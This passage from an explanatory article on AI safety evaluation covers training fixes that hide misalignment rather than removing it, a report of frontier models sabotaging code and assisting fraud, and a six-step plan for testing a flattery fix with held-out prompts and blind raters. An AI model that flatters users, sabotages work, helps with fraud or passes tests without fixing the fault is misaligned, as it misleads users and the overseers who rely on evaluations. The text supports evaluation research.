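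This training almost solved the problem on that test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users face the dilemma and Claude advises them, improved the score on the original test just as much and gave the best overall result on the audits. The audits have errors too, but they can count against a fix, as they did with a method that Anthropic had developed itself.

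Other failures continue to appear in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described four more in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Anthropic used withheld tests more systematically when it had Claude devise fixes for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception, and with that many, some will score well by luck. So the researchers tested the best methods on benchmarks Claude had not seen, and with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations. They also rejected methods that lowered general capabilities, but acknowledge that the accepted ones may have damaged abilities they didn't measure.

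### A plan for the flattery example

The developer should save π₀'s answers and record which models wrote or labelled the data behind π₁. Before seeing any results, the developer should also set the test prompts, each judge's version and the largest acceptable loss on each axis, such as five points for helpfulness. The check then has six steps.

1. Test the target behaviour on 200 mediocre short stories and 200 other pieces of work, such as poems and business plans, that were not part of the training. People with relevant knowledge, who don't know which version wrote each comment, record whether it praises a quality that the work lacks. The fix has failed if false praise of stories hardly falls. If it falls from 60% to 20% for stories but only to 55% for the other work, the model has learned a narrow habit.

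2. Repeat the test with 100 stories that the raters consider good. It counts against the fix if π₁ criticises these much more often than the raters do, or if it avoids giving an opinion. Either result would mean that π₁ has replaced flattery with a different fault.

3. Use answer keys to test general knowledge and reactions to pushback. In half of the pushback questions, the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, and in the other half, the user offers good evidence against a wrong one. A loss of accuracy that could exceed the margin counts against the fix. So does a fall in how often π₁ accepts good evidence, which is the damage that the Llama-3.1 experiment on suppressing sycophancy revealed.

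4. Have both versions answer the 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and have people compare helpfulness and truthfulness separately wherever the answers differ. AI verdicts can add precision once the developer has calibrated them with human labels on both versions. In the example above, the change in helpfulness was −2.5 points, with an interval from −5.4 to +0.4. The fix fails this step, because the interval includes losses larger than five points, even though the drop is not statistically significant. If two judges of separate lineage disagree, people should look at those prompts before the developer relies on either judge.

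5. Search for unlisted changes, using realistic requests for feedback, ordinary questions and some longer conversations, which would require extending Pope and colleagues' method. The developer should first run the search on two batches of answers from π₀, where it should confirm almost nothing. When it compares π₀ with π₁, it should at least rediscover that π₁ praises less. If it doesn't, it is too weak to provide reassurance about side effects. People then read examples of each confirmed difference, and any that they consider harmful counts against the fix, even if the average scores in step 4 look fine.

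6. If any of these results leads the developer to retrain π₁, repeat the check with new prompts, including kinds of writing that the developer has not yet tried. The old prompts have now influenced the fix, so passing on them proves much less. A version that passes on the old prompts and fails on the new ones has learned the test, and the developer should not release it as a fix for flattery.
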